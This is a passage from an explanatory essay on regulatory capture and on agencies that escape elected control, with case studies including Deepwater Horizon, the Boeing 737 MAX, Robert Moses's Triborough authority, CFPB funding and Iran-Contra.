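In *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), the political scientist Marver Bernstein, drawing on Olney's letter, proposed that regulatory commissions go through a life cycle. A commission begins with a long campaign by people whom an industry has harmed. While young it is eager but inexperienced, and the industry's lawyers fight it in court. Then the campaigners assume they have won and turn to other things, so the mature commission deals mainly with the companies and starts to value good relations with them. In old age it protects the industry, until a scandal starts the cycle again.

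Capture may result from fading public interest rather than an agency's age. In Weingast's (1978) model, producers dominate an agency once the wider public stops rewarding politicians for caring about the issue. If the public starts rewarding them again, even an old agency can revive.

Commissioners in what Bernstein calls mature agencies can come to favor an industry without being bribed. They depend on its companies for data and technical advice, and an agency that relied on those companies for its AI systems would be dependent in a similar way. Some officials hope to work in the industry later. Others spend so much time with its managers that they come to share their outlook, which the law professor James Kwak calls cultural capture. Companies can also threaten an unfriendly regulator with lawsuits or political retaliation.

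In the delegation model described earlier, the prospect of an industry job or an outlook shared with the industry increases the agency's bias, b. The model also assumes that the agency sees the shock for itself. But an agency that depends on the industry's data learns of the shock from a company, so even an unbiased regulator may choose what the company wants.

### Stigler's market for regulation

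Bernstein thought commissions started out serving the public, but the economist George Stigler doubted that most of them ever had. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. The government can give an industry money, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. Stigler thought a powerful industry would usually rather have the government keep out competitors than give it money, because newcomers would arrive to share the money.

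According to Stigler's figures, American quotas on imported oil raised the price of petroleum products by $5 billion a year or more. As with the Corps' dams, the cost was widely spread, at about $25 a year for each American. That was too little to change many votes, but the quotas were worth enough to refiners to justify hiring lobbyists and paying for campaigns. A politician who refused such favours to ten large industries would face determined opposition from all of them, and very few voters would reward the refusal.

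Stigler tested the argument on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking short-distance freight from the railroads but were much less competitive over long distances. If railroads influenced the limits, states where the average rail journey was short should have had stricter ones. Farmers who owned trucks would want looser limits, and better roads could bear heavier trucks. For four-wheeled trucks in the 48 states, Stigler estimated:

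W = 12.28 + 0.0336T + 0.0287H + 0.2641R

W is the weight limit in thousands of pounds, T the number of farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers, H the average rail haul in miles, and R the percentage of highways with a high-quality surface. So a state whose average haul was 100 miles longer allowed trucks to weigh about 2,900 pounds more. The three factors accounted for half of the variation in weight limits between states. For six-wheeled trucks they accounted for only a quarter, and the effect of road quality was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

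This pattern is consistent with railroads lobbying hardest where trucks threatened them most. But average haul is only a rough stand-in for the railroads' interests, and it doesn't show what they did. Texas and Louisiana provide better evidence. They limited loads to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. According to a critique in ProMarket, Stigler ran only the most basic regressions and claimed only a "modicum" of support for his theory.

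State legislatures passed most of the truck limits. If railroads obtained those limits by offering political support, they offered it to elected politicians, and no agency escaped control. Stigler's theory is therefore mainly about what elected officials will do for an industry in return for its support, and is much less informative about whether an agency obeys those officials.

### Why the industry doesn't get everything

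Stigler's own result suggests that farmers and road users influenced the limits as well as railroads. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, extended the theory to include the influence of groups outside the industry. His regulator sets a price, p, to maximize political support, M, which rises with the industry's profit, π, and falls as consumers pay more.

Let g be the extra profit from raising the price by a dollar, v the support gained from each dollar of profit, and a the support lost from consumers when the price rises by a dollar. The regulator keeps raising the price until

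v × g = a

The regulator stops raising the price when the industry's gratitude for another small increase (g) would only just make up for the consumers' anger (a). If consumers react at all, a is greater than zero, so g must be too. The industry could therefore still make more money at a higher price than the one the regulator sets.

Suppose a product costs $20 to make and customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars. A monopolist would charge $60 and make a profit of $1,600. Suppose also that the regulator wants as much political support as possible, and that it gains one unit of support from the industry for each dollar of profit and loses 40 units from consumers for each dollar added to the price. It then sets the price at $40, and the industry makes a profit of $1,200. If consumers ignored the regulator, it would choose the monopolist's price. If they withdrew twice as much support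 for each dollar added, the price would fall to $20 and the industry would make no profit.

Peltzman concluded that regulators will not serve a single economic interest exclusively. He expected them to favour producers more in depressions and consumers more when the economy is growing. Capture is therefore harder to recognise, since a regulator balancing everyone's votes will often do something the industry likes.

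### What would count as proof

People blamed regulatory capture for the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and many other failures, often on little evidence. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a stricter standard. Anyone alleging capture should offer a definition of the public interest that others could refute, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interests. They should also show that the industry deliberately pushed for this shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that statutes can supply the benchmark, since elected officials passed them.

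An industry's gain from a regulation doesn't prove that it captured the regulator, because nearly every regulation makes somebody richer. Olney's letter doesn't prove capture either, since it only predicted what the Interstate Commerce Commission would do. In 1927, the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later scholars attributed the decision to pressure from existing stations. Moss and Jonathan Decker found essentially no evidence of such pressure, and listeners and radio manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

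Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that the standard will miss some real cases, because companies rarely write down their intentions. They think diagnosing capture where there is none is the bigger problem now, partly because people who believe an agency is captured often want to abolish it. Suppose a regulation brings benefits of 100 and costs 60, and industry influence wastes another 25. The public still gains 15. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, and reform makes more sense than abolition. If the influence wasted 50, the public would lose 10, and the capture would be strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect in *Conclusion* that strong capture is rare.

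They also point out that industries now try to weaken regulation more often than to use it against competitors. They call it "corrosive capture" when an industry succeeds in weakening regulation. Deregulation would hardly cure this kind of capture, since it would give the industry what it wanted.

### Offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed eleven workers and started the largest oil spill in American history. The regulator was the Minerals Management Service (MMS), an Interior Department agency that leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and enforced the safety rules.

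*Captured by Disaster* (Carrigan, 2014) observes that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) looked like the clearest case of capture in recent history. Its employees had taken gifts from oil companies, and some had used drugs and had sex with people from the industry. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service's dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reported that the agency had accepted a BP spill plan that listed walruses among the Gulf's marine mammals and did not explain how to stop a deepwater blowout. Six years earlier, a consultant had warned that the device meant to seal a runaway well might fail in deep water, but MMS had required no changes.

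Workers' safety is a firmer benchmark than the law, because the law left the secretary of the interior to balance drilling against environmental protection. Graham and Reilly, who led the presidential commission on the spill, told Congress that American offshore workers had a higher reported death rate than those in Britain, Norway, Canada or Australia (*Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*, 2011).

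It is also fairly clear that regulation had fallen behind the risks. No rule specified how to carry out a crucial pressure test of the well's cement seal, and the crew wrongly concluded that the seal had passed. Officials blamed a 30-day legal deadline for their decision to waive environmental reviews, but the Union of Concerned Scientists cites a finding in a 2008 lawsuit that the 30 days began only once the agency considered a drilling plan complete.

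The hardest part is showing that the industry caused this. The commission wrote that the industry had "regularly and intensely resisted" stronger oversight (quoted in Grossman 2011). But Graham and Reilly also blamed politicians' desire for lease revenue, and said the agency lacked staff and expertise. Carrigan argues in *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) that most of the misconduct took place in the revenue office, far from the safety regulators. For years, Congress had questioned MMS mainly about revenue and paid little attention to safety.

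Carrigan's defence has limits, because some safety inspectors misbehaved too. In May 2010 Interior's inspector general reported that inspectors in Louisiana had accepted gifts from companies, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. Still, the evidence supports a mixed verdict. Oil companies helped keep regulation weak, but MMS was also largely giving presidents and Congress the oil and money they wanted.

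More obedience to elected officials would not have solved that problem. The commission therefore recommended an independent safety agency whose head would serve a fixed term spanning more than one presidency. The Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report* records that Interior had begun splitting MMS within a month of the explosion, putting leasing, safety and revenue in separate offices. But the split was made by order of the secretary, so a later secretary could reverse it. Carrigan has since argued in a book that combining regulation with other tasks is sometimes better than separating them.

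### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never employed enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to check for it. Boeing pays the people who decide, on the government's behalf, whether parts of Boeing's designs meet the rules. The FAA delegated much of the checking of the 737 MAX, which it approved in 2017, to Boeing employees.

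The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down on the reading of a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. In January 2021, to settle a criminal charge, it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots would need. Boeing wanted to spare its customers the expense of simulator training. (A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.)

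This case easily meets much of the standard. The FAA's duty was to approve only safe aircraft, it approved one that it later grounded for 20 months, and Boeing had acted deliberately. But a company needs to deceive a regulator only if the regulator might otherwise refuse it. On MCAS, the FAA therefore looks more like a principal whose agent misled it than an agency that had adopted Boeing's aims.

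The House transportation committee's report *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) contains better evidence of capture. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables, and over lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of responding employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf said they had perceived possible undue pressure. Elected officials had also encouraged the delegation of this work to Boeing. Congress passed a law extending delegation in October 2018, and the president signed it about three weeks before the first MAX crash.

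In 2019 the FAA took back the final inspection of each new MAX from Boeing. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose critical safety information and gave the FAA more say over who may act on its behalf. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that should have held it. The FAA then limited Boeing's production, but in September 2025, about six years after taking back the final inspections, it began letting Boeing sign off some of its own aircraft again.

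### The board that let competition in

The Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. Stigler noted in 1971 that it had never let a new major airline start. In the early 1970s it almost stopped awarding new routes even to existing airlines. At Senate hearings in 1975, a Justice Department official said regulators like the board had generally used their discretion in favour of the companies they regulated. Carpenter and Moss think the board probably comes closer than any other American agency to meeting their standard for capture, but they still find proof of the industry's action and intent "elusive".

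The board then began to relax its restrictions under John Robson, whom President Ford appointed. Alfred Kahn, an economist whom President Carter made chairman in 1977, went much further, approving deep discounts and letting more airlines compete for the same routes. Most large airlines opposed deregulation, although United supported it. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

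Stigler's theory does not easily explain airline deregulation, because scattered passengers defeated a small and well-organised industry. Nor does Bernstein's theory that agencies become captured as they age, since the board was almost 40 years old. One reply is that the airlines had less to lose than it seemed. They could not compete on price, so they had spent much of their protected profit on frequent, half-empty flights. That helps to explain why their resistance weakened, but they did resist. Elected officials were able to control a captured agency by the usual means once they cared enough to use them. Presidents who wanted competition appointed people who believed in it, and senators had made high fares a public issue.

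### Jobs after office

Public attention works as a remedy, but it tends not to last. In a study that Moss and Carpenter summarise, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that mine safety regulators became more aggressive after well-publicised disasters. Carrigan describes in *Reform in Real Time* how attention to the Gulf spill faded. Reformers therefore look for rules that work without public attention, such as limits on moving between an agency and the industry it regulates.

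In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann tested whether such moves affect officials' decisions by following American patent examiners who left to work for firms whose applications they had judged. These examiners had granted significantly more patents to their future employers, and were also lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest when the firms were recruiting, and the patents tended to be of lower quality. A shared outlook alone can't easily explain this pattern, because it wouldn't rise and fall with job openings.

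The prospect of a private job can also make regulators tougher. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and colleagues studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the commission had generally pursued their cases more aggressively, although those based in Washington showed some signs of leniency. A trial lawyer who wants defense work benefits from showing skill in court, unlike a patent examiner, who can please a future employer by granting its patent.

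A ban on all private work would therefore make it harder to hire some of the best enforcers as well as the lenient examiners. A narrower rule could stop officials from joining a company soon after ruling on its applications. American law mostly restricts what former officials may do for a new employer, such as representing it in a case they once handled, and usually leaves them free to take the job.

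## Agencies and operations with money of their own

Most of the agencies described so far needed a legislature to vote them money every year. An agency that collects its own income can keep operating against the wishes of many legislators if they cannot pass a law to stop it.

### What an annual vote does

The American Constitution lets the government spend money from the Treasury only when a law provides it. Since 1849, a separate law has generally required officials to pay into the Treasury any money they receive for the government. An agency that Congress refuses to fund therefore usually cannot make up the loss by selling something or finding a donor.

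Annual funding also changes who has to agree before a programme ends. If a programme gets its money one year at a time, the House can end it by refusing to pass any bill that pays for it, whatever the Senate and the president think. If a permanent law funds the programme through fees, ending it takes a new law, so the House, the Senate and the president must normally all agree. If each of the three is as likely as not to want the programme ended, and they decide independently, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one wants to end it and a one in eight chance that all three do.

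Real politicians influence one another, and a chamber that delays a budget also delays things it wants, so the true difference is smaller. The yearly budget request also gives legislators a regular occasion to ask what an agency has been doing. They can waste the occasion, as Hoover's subcommittee did, but an agency with its own income may never have to make the request.

### Robert Moses and the Triborough Bridge

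A public authority is a government corporation that borrows against its own income, such as tolls, instead of relying on taxes voted each year. The idea was still new in the United States when Robert Moses took it up in New York, according to Robert Caro's biography of him, *The Power Broker* (1974). The first large authority, the Port of New York Authority, was founded in 1921 and struggled until New York and New Jersey let it take over the profitable Holland Tunnel in 1930. Authorities spread during the Depression, when the federal government offered cities money for projects that could pay for themselves. State legislatures liked them partly because an authority's debts generally did not count towards constitutional limits on borrowing.

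Moses never won an election, and he lost his one race for governor badly in 1934. But he ran New York's parks and much of its road building, and held about a dozen public posts at his peak. In 1934 he took charge of building the Triborough Bridge, which links Manhattan, Queens and the Bronx. Until 1968 he controlled the authority that ran the bridge.

The authority raised money by selling bonds, contracts in which it promised investors that it would repay them and keep charging enough in tolls to do so. The Constitution forbids states to pass laws that impair contracts. Caro describes how Moses, a skilled drafter of statutes, took advantage of this by having the authority's powers written into its agreements with bondholders. If a later legislature took away one of those powers, it would be breaking a promise to investors, who could sue.

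In Public.Law's *N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 563*, New York State also promises holders of Triborough bonds issued after 1 January 1940 not to allow any new bridge, tunnel or road that would compete with the authority's main crossings. In a similar statute published by the New York State Senate, the state pledges not to limit the right to collect tolls on a smaller Long Island bridge until the bondholders are paid.

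Such promises have a legitimate purpose, since investors would charge far more for a loan if next year's legislature could abolish the tolls meant to repay it. But they also protect whoever is running the authority.

### Where a dollar of tolls went

The toll was 25 cents when the bridge opened in 1936. If a city department had run the bridge, the tolls would have gone to the city treasury, and elected officials would have decided whether to spend them on roads, schools or a tax cut. The Triborough authority kept them instead. A later Triborough bond resolution, published by the MTA, the regional transport authority that took over Triborough, sets out a typical route for the money. Tolls go into a revenue fund, money for bondholders goes into a debt service fund, and what remains goes into a general fund.

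Suppose running the bridge costs 20 cents of the dollar, and interest and repayment take another 40. The authority can spend the remaining 40 cents on something else or use it to borrow more. At 4 percent interest over 30 years, 40 cents a year would repay a loan of about $6.90. If lenders, for safety, require the money available to exceed the payments by half, the loan falls to about $4.60. On the same terms, a surplus of $10 million a year would let the authority raise about $115 million at once, without asking taxpayers or legislators for it.

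That borrowing also let Moses keep the authority in existence. It was originally supposed to dissolve once it had paid off its bonds, and the bridge would then have been free to cross. By Caro's account, Moses got the law amended in 1937 so that the authority could issue new bonds to replace old ones before they fell due, and borrow for other projects at the same time. An authority with a 30-year loan would dissolve after 30 years, but a second 30-year loan in year 20 would keep it going until year 50, and a third in year 40 until year 70. A release from the Triborough Bridge Authority (1945) announced one such sale of new bonds, to pay for improvements and overdue maintenance.

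Each project could thus help pay for the next. Moses could also offer a mayor a finished plan, with engineers and much of the money already in place, which the city's own departments could not. Robert Wagner, who became mayor in 1954, tried to leave Moses off the City Planning Commission. According to Caro, Moses threatened to give up his other city posts, brought Wagner a blank appointment form, and got him to sign it. The bond contracts did not oblige Wagner to sign. He seems to have decided that losing Moses would be worse than putting up with him, as attorneys general did with Hoover.

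### What stopped him

The federal government had power over Moses while he needed its money. In 1934 the Roosevelt administration, which disliked him, threatened to cut off funds for the Triborough Bridge unless he left the authority. The public took Moses's side, and the administration gave up the following year. Once the bridge was earning tolls and private investors were buying its bonds, the federal government could no longer make that threat.

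The federal government could still refuse Moses permission to build. In 1939 he proposed a bridge from Brooklyn to the Battery, at the southern tip of Manhattan, where the city had been planning a tunnel. Civic groups objected that it would ruin the waterfront, but city and state politicians approved it. A bridge over navigable water also needed the consent of the War Department, and that July the secretary of war, Harry Woodring, refused, saying that an enemy could bomb the bridge and block the way to the Brooklyn Navy Yard. Two older bridges already stood between the yard and the sea, so Caro and many others have suspected that President Roosevelt was behind the decision. Whatever the motive, an official whose approval Moses needed could stop him, even though people who controlled budgets could not. The defeat did not weaken Moses's bridge authority for long. In 1946 it absorbed the agency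 responsible for the tunnel, and it collected the tolls when the tunnel opened in 1950.

In 1966 Mayor John Lindsay tried to merge Triborough with the city's transit system, so that drivers' tolls could help pay for the subway. Moses and his allies argued that this would break the bond contracts, and the legislature did not pass Lindsay's bill. Governor Nelson Rockefeller succeeded two years later with a larger merger that put Triborough under the new Metropolitan Transportation Authority.

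Chase Manhattan Bank, the trustee for Triborough's bondholders, sued to protect their contract. The bank's president was the governor's brother, David Rockefeller. The two sides settled, and according to Caro the bondholders got an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest. Moses had expected an important job in the new organisation, but he became a consultant with no power.

The settlement exposed a weakness in Moses's position. The contracts protected the bondholders, who had no particular loyalty to him and could drop their objections in return for payment. The governor's brother ran the trustee bank, an unusual circumstance that made the settlement possible. If the bondholders had fought on, they might well have won. In 1977 the Supreme Court struck down New York and New Jersey's repeal of a promise to Port Authority bondholders to restrict the use of the authority's income for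 passenger trains. But the Court allowed states to alter such contracts when this is reasonable and necessary for an important public purpose.

Rockefeller's remedy has lasted more than half a century, and surplus bridge tolls still help pay for trains and buses. But the money went to a larger public authority, not back to a city council.

### How powerful was Moses?

Caro portrays Moses as shaping New York largely as he liked for more than thirty years, evicting hundreds of thousands of people and depriving public transport of money. Later historians have objected that this gives him too much credit and too much blame. In *The New York Approach* (1993), Joel Schwartz showed that liberal reformers, civic leaders and property interests had wanted much of the city's slum clearance and started planning for it before Moses took over. Hilary Ballon and Kenneth Jackson's *Robert Moses and the Modern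 City* (2007) gave him more credit than Caro did for parks, pools and roads that New York still needs. Jackson also pointed out that other American cities built expressways and cleared slums in the same years without anyone like Moses.

That comparison is a good reason not to blame Triborough's bonds for everything that happened to New York. Federal money paid for most of the slum clearance and much of the later expressway building. The Board of Estimate, made up of the mayor and other elected officials, approved the routes. An expressway that both Moses and the politicians wanted is little evidence of his autonomy. Cases where they clearly disagreed are better evidence, and in those he beat Wagner and Lindsay but lost to Woodring and Rockefeller.

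Caro's explanation of how Triborough worked has held up better than his portrayal of Moses as deciding nearly everything. The revisionists mostly dispute what Moses did to the city and how much of it was his idea. They have not shown that a mayor could have spent Triborough's surplus on the subway before 1968.

### A lawful exception: the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Congress sometimes frees a federal agency from annual votes on its funding. It created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 to police lenders after the financial crisis. The director decides how much money the bureau needs, up to a legal cap, and the Federal Reserve must provide it. Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory in Rise Economy* (2026) notes that Congress deliberately put this arrangement outside the yearly budget.

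A group of lenders argued that this was unconstitutional, and in May 2024 the Supreme Court ruled against them, seven to two. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that authorises spending from an identified source of public money for stated purposes. It does not have to be annual. Congress had therefore chosen to make the bureau independent, and it could reverse or reduce that independence. American Banker's *Vought capitulates to court order, asks for CFPB funding* (2026) reports that Congress cut the cap to $445 million the next year, compared with $785.4 million in 2024.

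The more serious threat came from inside the bureau. Its acting director, Russell Vought, belonged to an administration that wanted it much smaller, and he declined to ask for money. The law lets the bureau draw on the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", and in November 2025 Justice Department lawyers argued that the Federal Reserve had none because it was running at a loss. Judge Amy Berman Jackson, quoted by Fortune (2025), called this "an unsupported and transparent attempt to starve" the bureau. She ruled that "combined earnings" meant everything the Federal Reserve earns, and Vought then requested the money.

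A California court rejected the same theory in March 2026. A third judge did so on 28 September (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*), in a case brought by a coalition of 22 state attorneys general (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded*). So the bureau has its funding for now, but the fight over its staff goes on. In June an appeals court stopped the administration from dismissing most of them, according to *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* describes the ruling more narrowly, as sending a revised plan to a lower court for review. Vought, who has since left, told a House panel that the bureau should not "exist in its current form" and asked for tighter limits on its money (Law360,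 *'Bind Our Agency'*).

The bureau's founders had worried that a hostile Congress would refuse to fund it. They gave a single official the power to request money, but this offered little protection against a president who could choose that official. Moses did not have this problem because he controlled both the income and the authority that collected it.

### Iran-Contra: finding money that Congress had refused

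The Iran-Contra affair was an attempt to use money from outside the budget for a policy Congress had explicitly prohibited. The Contras were rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and the Reagan administration supported them through the CIA. Congress grew doubtful and passed a series of restrictions called the Boland Amendments, named after Representative Edward Boland. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Iran/contra*, part of special prosecutor Lawrence Walsh's final report, lists them. The first, in late 1982, barred the CIA from spending money to overthrow the Nicaraguan government. A compromise a year later capped aid at $24 million. In October 1984 Congress barred the CIA, the Defense Department and "any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities" from supporting military operations in Nicaragua, even indirectly.

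Reagan had told his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, to keep the Contras alive "body and soul". McFarlane gave the job to Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel on the National Security Council staff, which normally advised the president and did not run operations.

Foreign governments provided the first money. By May 1984 McFarlane had persuaded Saudi Arabia to give $1 million a month, an amount it doubled the following February. At a White House meeting in June 1984, Secretary of State George Shultz warned that asking other countries for money might be an "impeachable offense". McFarlane agreed that nobody should approach a foreign government before the attorney general gave an opinion, but did not mention that he already had the Saudis' money.

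Governments that gave this kind of help expected something in return. In April 1985 Reagan asked the president of Honduras by telephone to release a shipment of ammunition for the Contras. The Honduran president reminded him that a delegation would soon be in Washington to discuss $15 million in aid. The administration could thus use aid that Congress had voted for one purpose to get help with another that Congress had forbidden.

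North also raised money from wealthy Americans through two fundraisers, Carl Channell and Richard Miller, who offered large donors private meetings with Reagan and passed the money through a tax-exempt foundation. *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987) put the total at $10 million, of which only about $2.7 million reached the accounts that supplied the Contras. More than $1 million paid for publicity, including television advertisements in the districts of congressmen who might change their votes on Contra aid. Most of the rest went to salaries and expenses.

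### How the missile sales made money

The third source came from a separate secret policy. In 1985 and 1986 Reagan approved sales of American missiles to Iran, despite an embargo, hoping to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon. North used the same two middlemen, retired air force general Richard Secord and his business partner Albert Hakim, for the Iranian missiles and the Contras' weapons. Together they controlled a network of companies and Swiss bank accounts that Secord later called "the Enterprise".

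The Office of Independent Counsel's *The Enterprise and Its Finances* traces the money deal by deal. In February 1986 the Enterprise sold Iran 1,000 anti-tank missiles for $10,000 each, for which the Defense Department charged $3,700 each. North told the department and the CIA that Secord would receive only $6,000 per missile. Of the $10 million the buyers paid, $3.7 million went to the government and about $716,000 to delivery, which left the Enterprise with $5.6 million. That spring it sold Iran spare parts for anti-aircraft missiles at 3.7 times their true cost.

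These are the Office of Independent Counsel's main totals. They overlap, so they do not add up to a single sum.

| Money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Saudi gifts to the Contras | $32 million |
| Everything that reached the Enterprise's Swiss accounts | More than $47.6 million |
| Payments in 1986 for American weapons, from Iran and Israel | $30.3 million |
| What the United States received for those weapons | $12.2 million |
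| Public money the Enterprise kept, after expenses | About $16 million |
| The Enterprise's spending on the Contras, from all sources | $17.6 million |
| Arms-sale money that provably went to the Contras | $3.6 million |
| Left in the accounts when Switzerland froze them | $7.8 million |

The "diversion" to the Contras was less than a quarter of the public money that went missing. Investigators had to work out the figure by subtraction because the Enterprise mixed all its funds together. It spent at least $6.7 million on the Contras after the February sale, and donors gave only $3.1 million for them in that time, so at least $3.6 million must have come from the missile sales. Another $1.1 million probably did too.

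North and his superiors had escaped Congress's accountants, and had none of their own to check how Secord and Hakim handled the money. Secord and Hakim each took more than $1.5 million in profits from selling weapons to the Contras. They set up a company with almost the same name as their Portuguese supplier, so that their mark-up would look like the supplier's price. In 1986 they paid dealers $3.1 million for a shipload of arms that never reached the Contras. They sold it for only $1.2 million to the CIA, which did not know whose cargo it was buying, and still shared out $861,000 as profit. North and his superior John Poindexter, who had replaced McFarlane, both testified that they did not know most of the arms-sale profits were staying with the Enterprise. If that is true, their agents were acting without their knowledge, just as they were acting without Congress's.

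William Casey, the CIA's director, may have wanted to make the arrangement permanent. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *The Flow of Funds*, North testified that Casey hoped for an overseas body that would be "self-financing, independent of appropriated monies" and able to carry out similar operations elsewhere. Congress could have learned of such a body only by accident. But Casey was dead by the time North testified, and two senior CIA officials denied that he would have approved. North was trying to defend himself, and he also said that nobody had carried out the plan. It was at least feasible, since the Enterprise already owned aircraft and a ship and had an airstrip in Costa Rica.

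### Exposure and shredding

Congress had plenty of warning. Newspapers reported in the summer of 1985 that North was helping the Contras, and the chairmen of two House panels wrote to McFarlane to ask about it. McFarlane found memoranda in the files suggesting that the reports were true, withheld them, and sent false denials. In August 1986 North gave similar denials in person to eleven members of the House Intelligence Committee, who believed him. Poindexter sent North a message saying "Well done." The "fire alarm" that McCubbins and Schwartz describe had worked, but Congress then relied on the officials it suspected to tell it whether the reports were true.

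On 5 October 1986 Nicaraguan soldiers shot down one of the Enterprise's planes and captured an American crewman, Eugene Hasenfus. Officials told Congress that the government had nothing to do with the flight. On 17 October Congress released $100 million in new aid to the Contras. The secret came out through the other operation, after a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales to Iran on 3 November.

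In October, North had started destroying records of his payments to the Contras. On 21 November, after Attorney General Edwin Meese asked to see the council's files, North shredded stacks of documents. Poindexter destroyed what may have been the only signed copy of Reagan's order approving the trade of missiles for hostages. The next day, two of Meese's lawyers found a memorandum North had missed, which explained how the missile profits would help the Contras. Meese announced the diversion on 25 November.

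### Convictions, reversals and pardons

Walsh charged fourteen people. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *Concluding Observations*, juries convicted four and seven pleaded guilty. One case collapsed, and pardons ended the other two before trial.

Walsh's most important charge accused North, Poindexter, Secord and Hakim of conspiring to defraud the government by running a private war with public money, but it never reached a jury. The Office of Independent Counsel had to drop it against North in January 1989 because the administration refused to release a small amount of secret information needed for the trial. The people who controlled the secrets belonged to the executive branch that Walsh was investigating, and nobody could appeal their decision.

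Juries convicted North in 1989 on lesser charges, including destroying documents, and Poindexter in 1990 of conspiracy, false statements and obstructing Congress. To get their testimony at its televised hearings, Congress had promised both men that prosecutors would not use it against them. Appeals courts reversed both convictions because the trial courts had not made sure that witnesses were unaffected by that testimony. Congress got the quick public account it wanted, but its promise made the men very difficult to punish.

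On 24 December 1992 President George H. W. Bush, who had been Reagan's vice president, pardoned six officials, including McFarlane and the former defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. Weinberger's trial was less than two weeks away, and his lawyers had said they meant to call Bush as a witness. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Executive Summary* reports that Bush had also failed to hand over a relevant diary until that month. The criminal law did punish some of the private operators. Thomas Clines, who bought weapons for Secord, was convicted of hiding his income from the tax authorities, and his conviction stood.

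### Two readings of the affair

The majority on the congressional Iran-Contra committees, including three Republican senators, thought the president may run a programme only if Congress agrees to pay for it. They therefore saw getting the money from Saudi Arabia or from selling government missiles as an attack on Congress's main power. They blamed a "cabal of the zealots" for the operations, but held Reagan responsible for letting its members think they were doing what he wanted.

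Eight Republicans, including Cheney and Broomfield, dissented in *Minority Report*, calling the affair "mistakes in judgment, and nothing more". They said that Congress's power over money "does not make it supreme" in foreign policy. The president, they argued, could ask other countries and private citizens to help the Contras, and no statute could constitutionally stop him. They claimed that many of the central actions fell into a "constitutionally protected category", as quoted in a White House lawyer's memo on their constitutional chapter (Raul 1987, *Declassification of Report/House Minority*). They also thought the Boland Amendment did not cover the National Security Council, a view the president's own Intelligence Oversight Board had also taken (Levin Center 2022).

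The minority had a reasonable point about the wording, since the council was not an intelligence agency in the ordinary sense. But its staff were running a secret air force, so it is hard to argue that they were not involved in intelligence activities. The constitutional argument is much stronger for the Saudi gifts than for the missiles, which belonged to the United States. Cheney and his colleagues thought the law was unclear about who owned the profits, but they found no justification for the diversion.

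They also conceded that deceiving Congress was a fundamental mistake, and said that Reagan should have vetoed the 1984 amendment openly. In their account, the staff hid their work because they feared Congress would tighten the law if it found out. This was meant as a defence, since it implies that the staff did not think they were breaking existing law. But it also means that the staff kept Congress ignorant so that it would not use its power to stop them, which is an escape from elected control even if all the minority's legal arguments are right.

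It is harder to say whether the operation escaped the president's control. Walsh rejected the idea of a cabal, and the Office of Independent Counsel described the affair as an effort by the executive branch to evade Congress rather than a rogue operation. Reagan knew about the Saudi money, met donors and approved the missile sales. At a meeting in May 1986, he wondered aloud whether "Ollie's people" could help when the Contras ran short. He said he did not know that his staff were giving the Contras military advice and coordinating their supplies, but Poindexter and North testified that he was generally informed.

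Reagan also denied knowing about the diversion. Poindexter supported him, testifying that he had made the decision himself and kept it from the president to give him plausible deniability. North said he had assumed that Reagan approved. Walsh could not prove that Reagan knew, while the minority thought Reagan's diaries and several witnesses showed fairly conclusively that he did not. Because of the shredding, no one can be certain. If Poindexter told the truth, an unelected admiral decided, without asking the president, to spend millions of dollars of public money on a war that Congress had refused to fund.

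## Security services that dominated elected governments abroad

Oliver North had to hide his operation because Congress could have stopped it. Generals and intelligence officers in some countries have had less need for secrecy because they could remove the politicians who objected.

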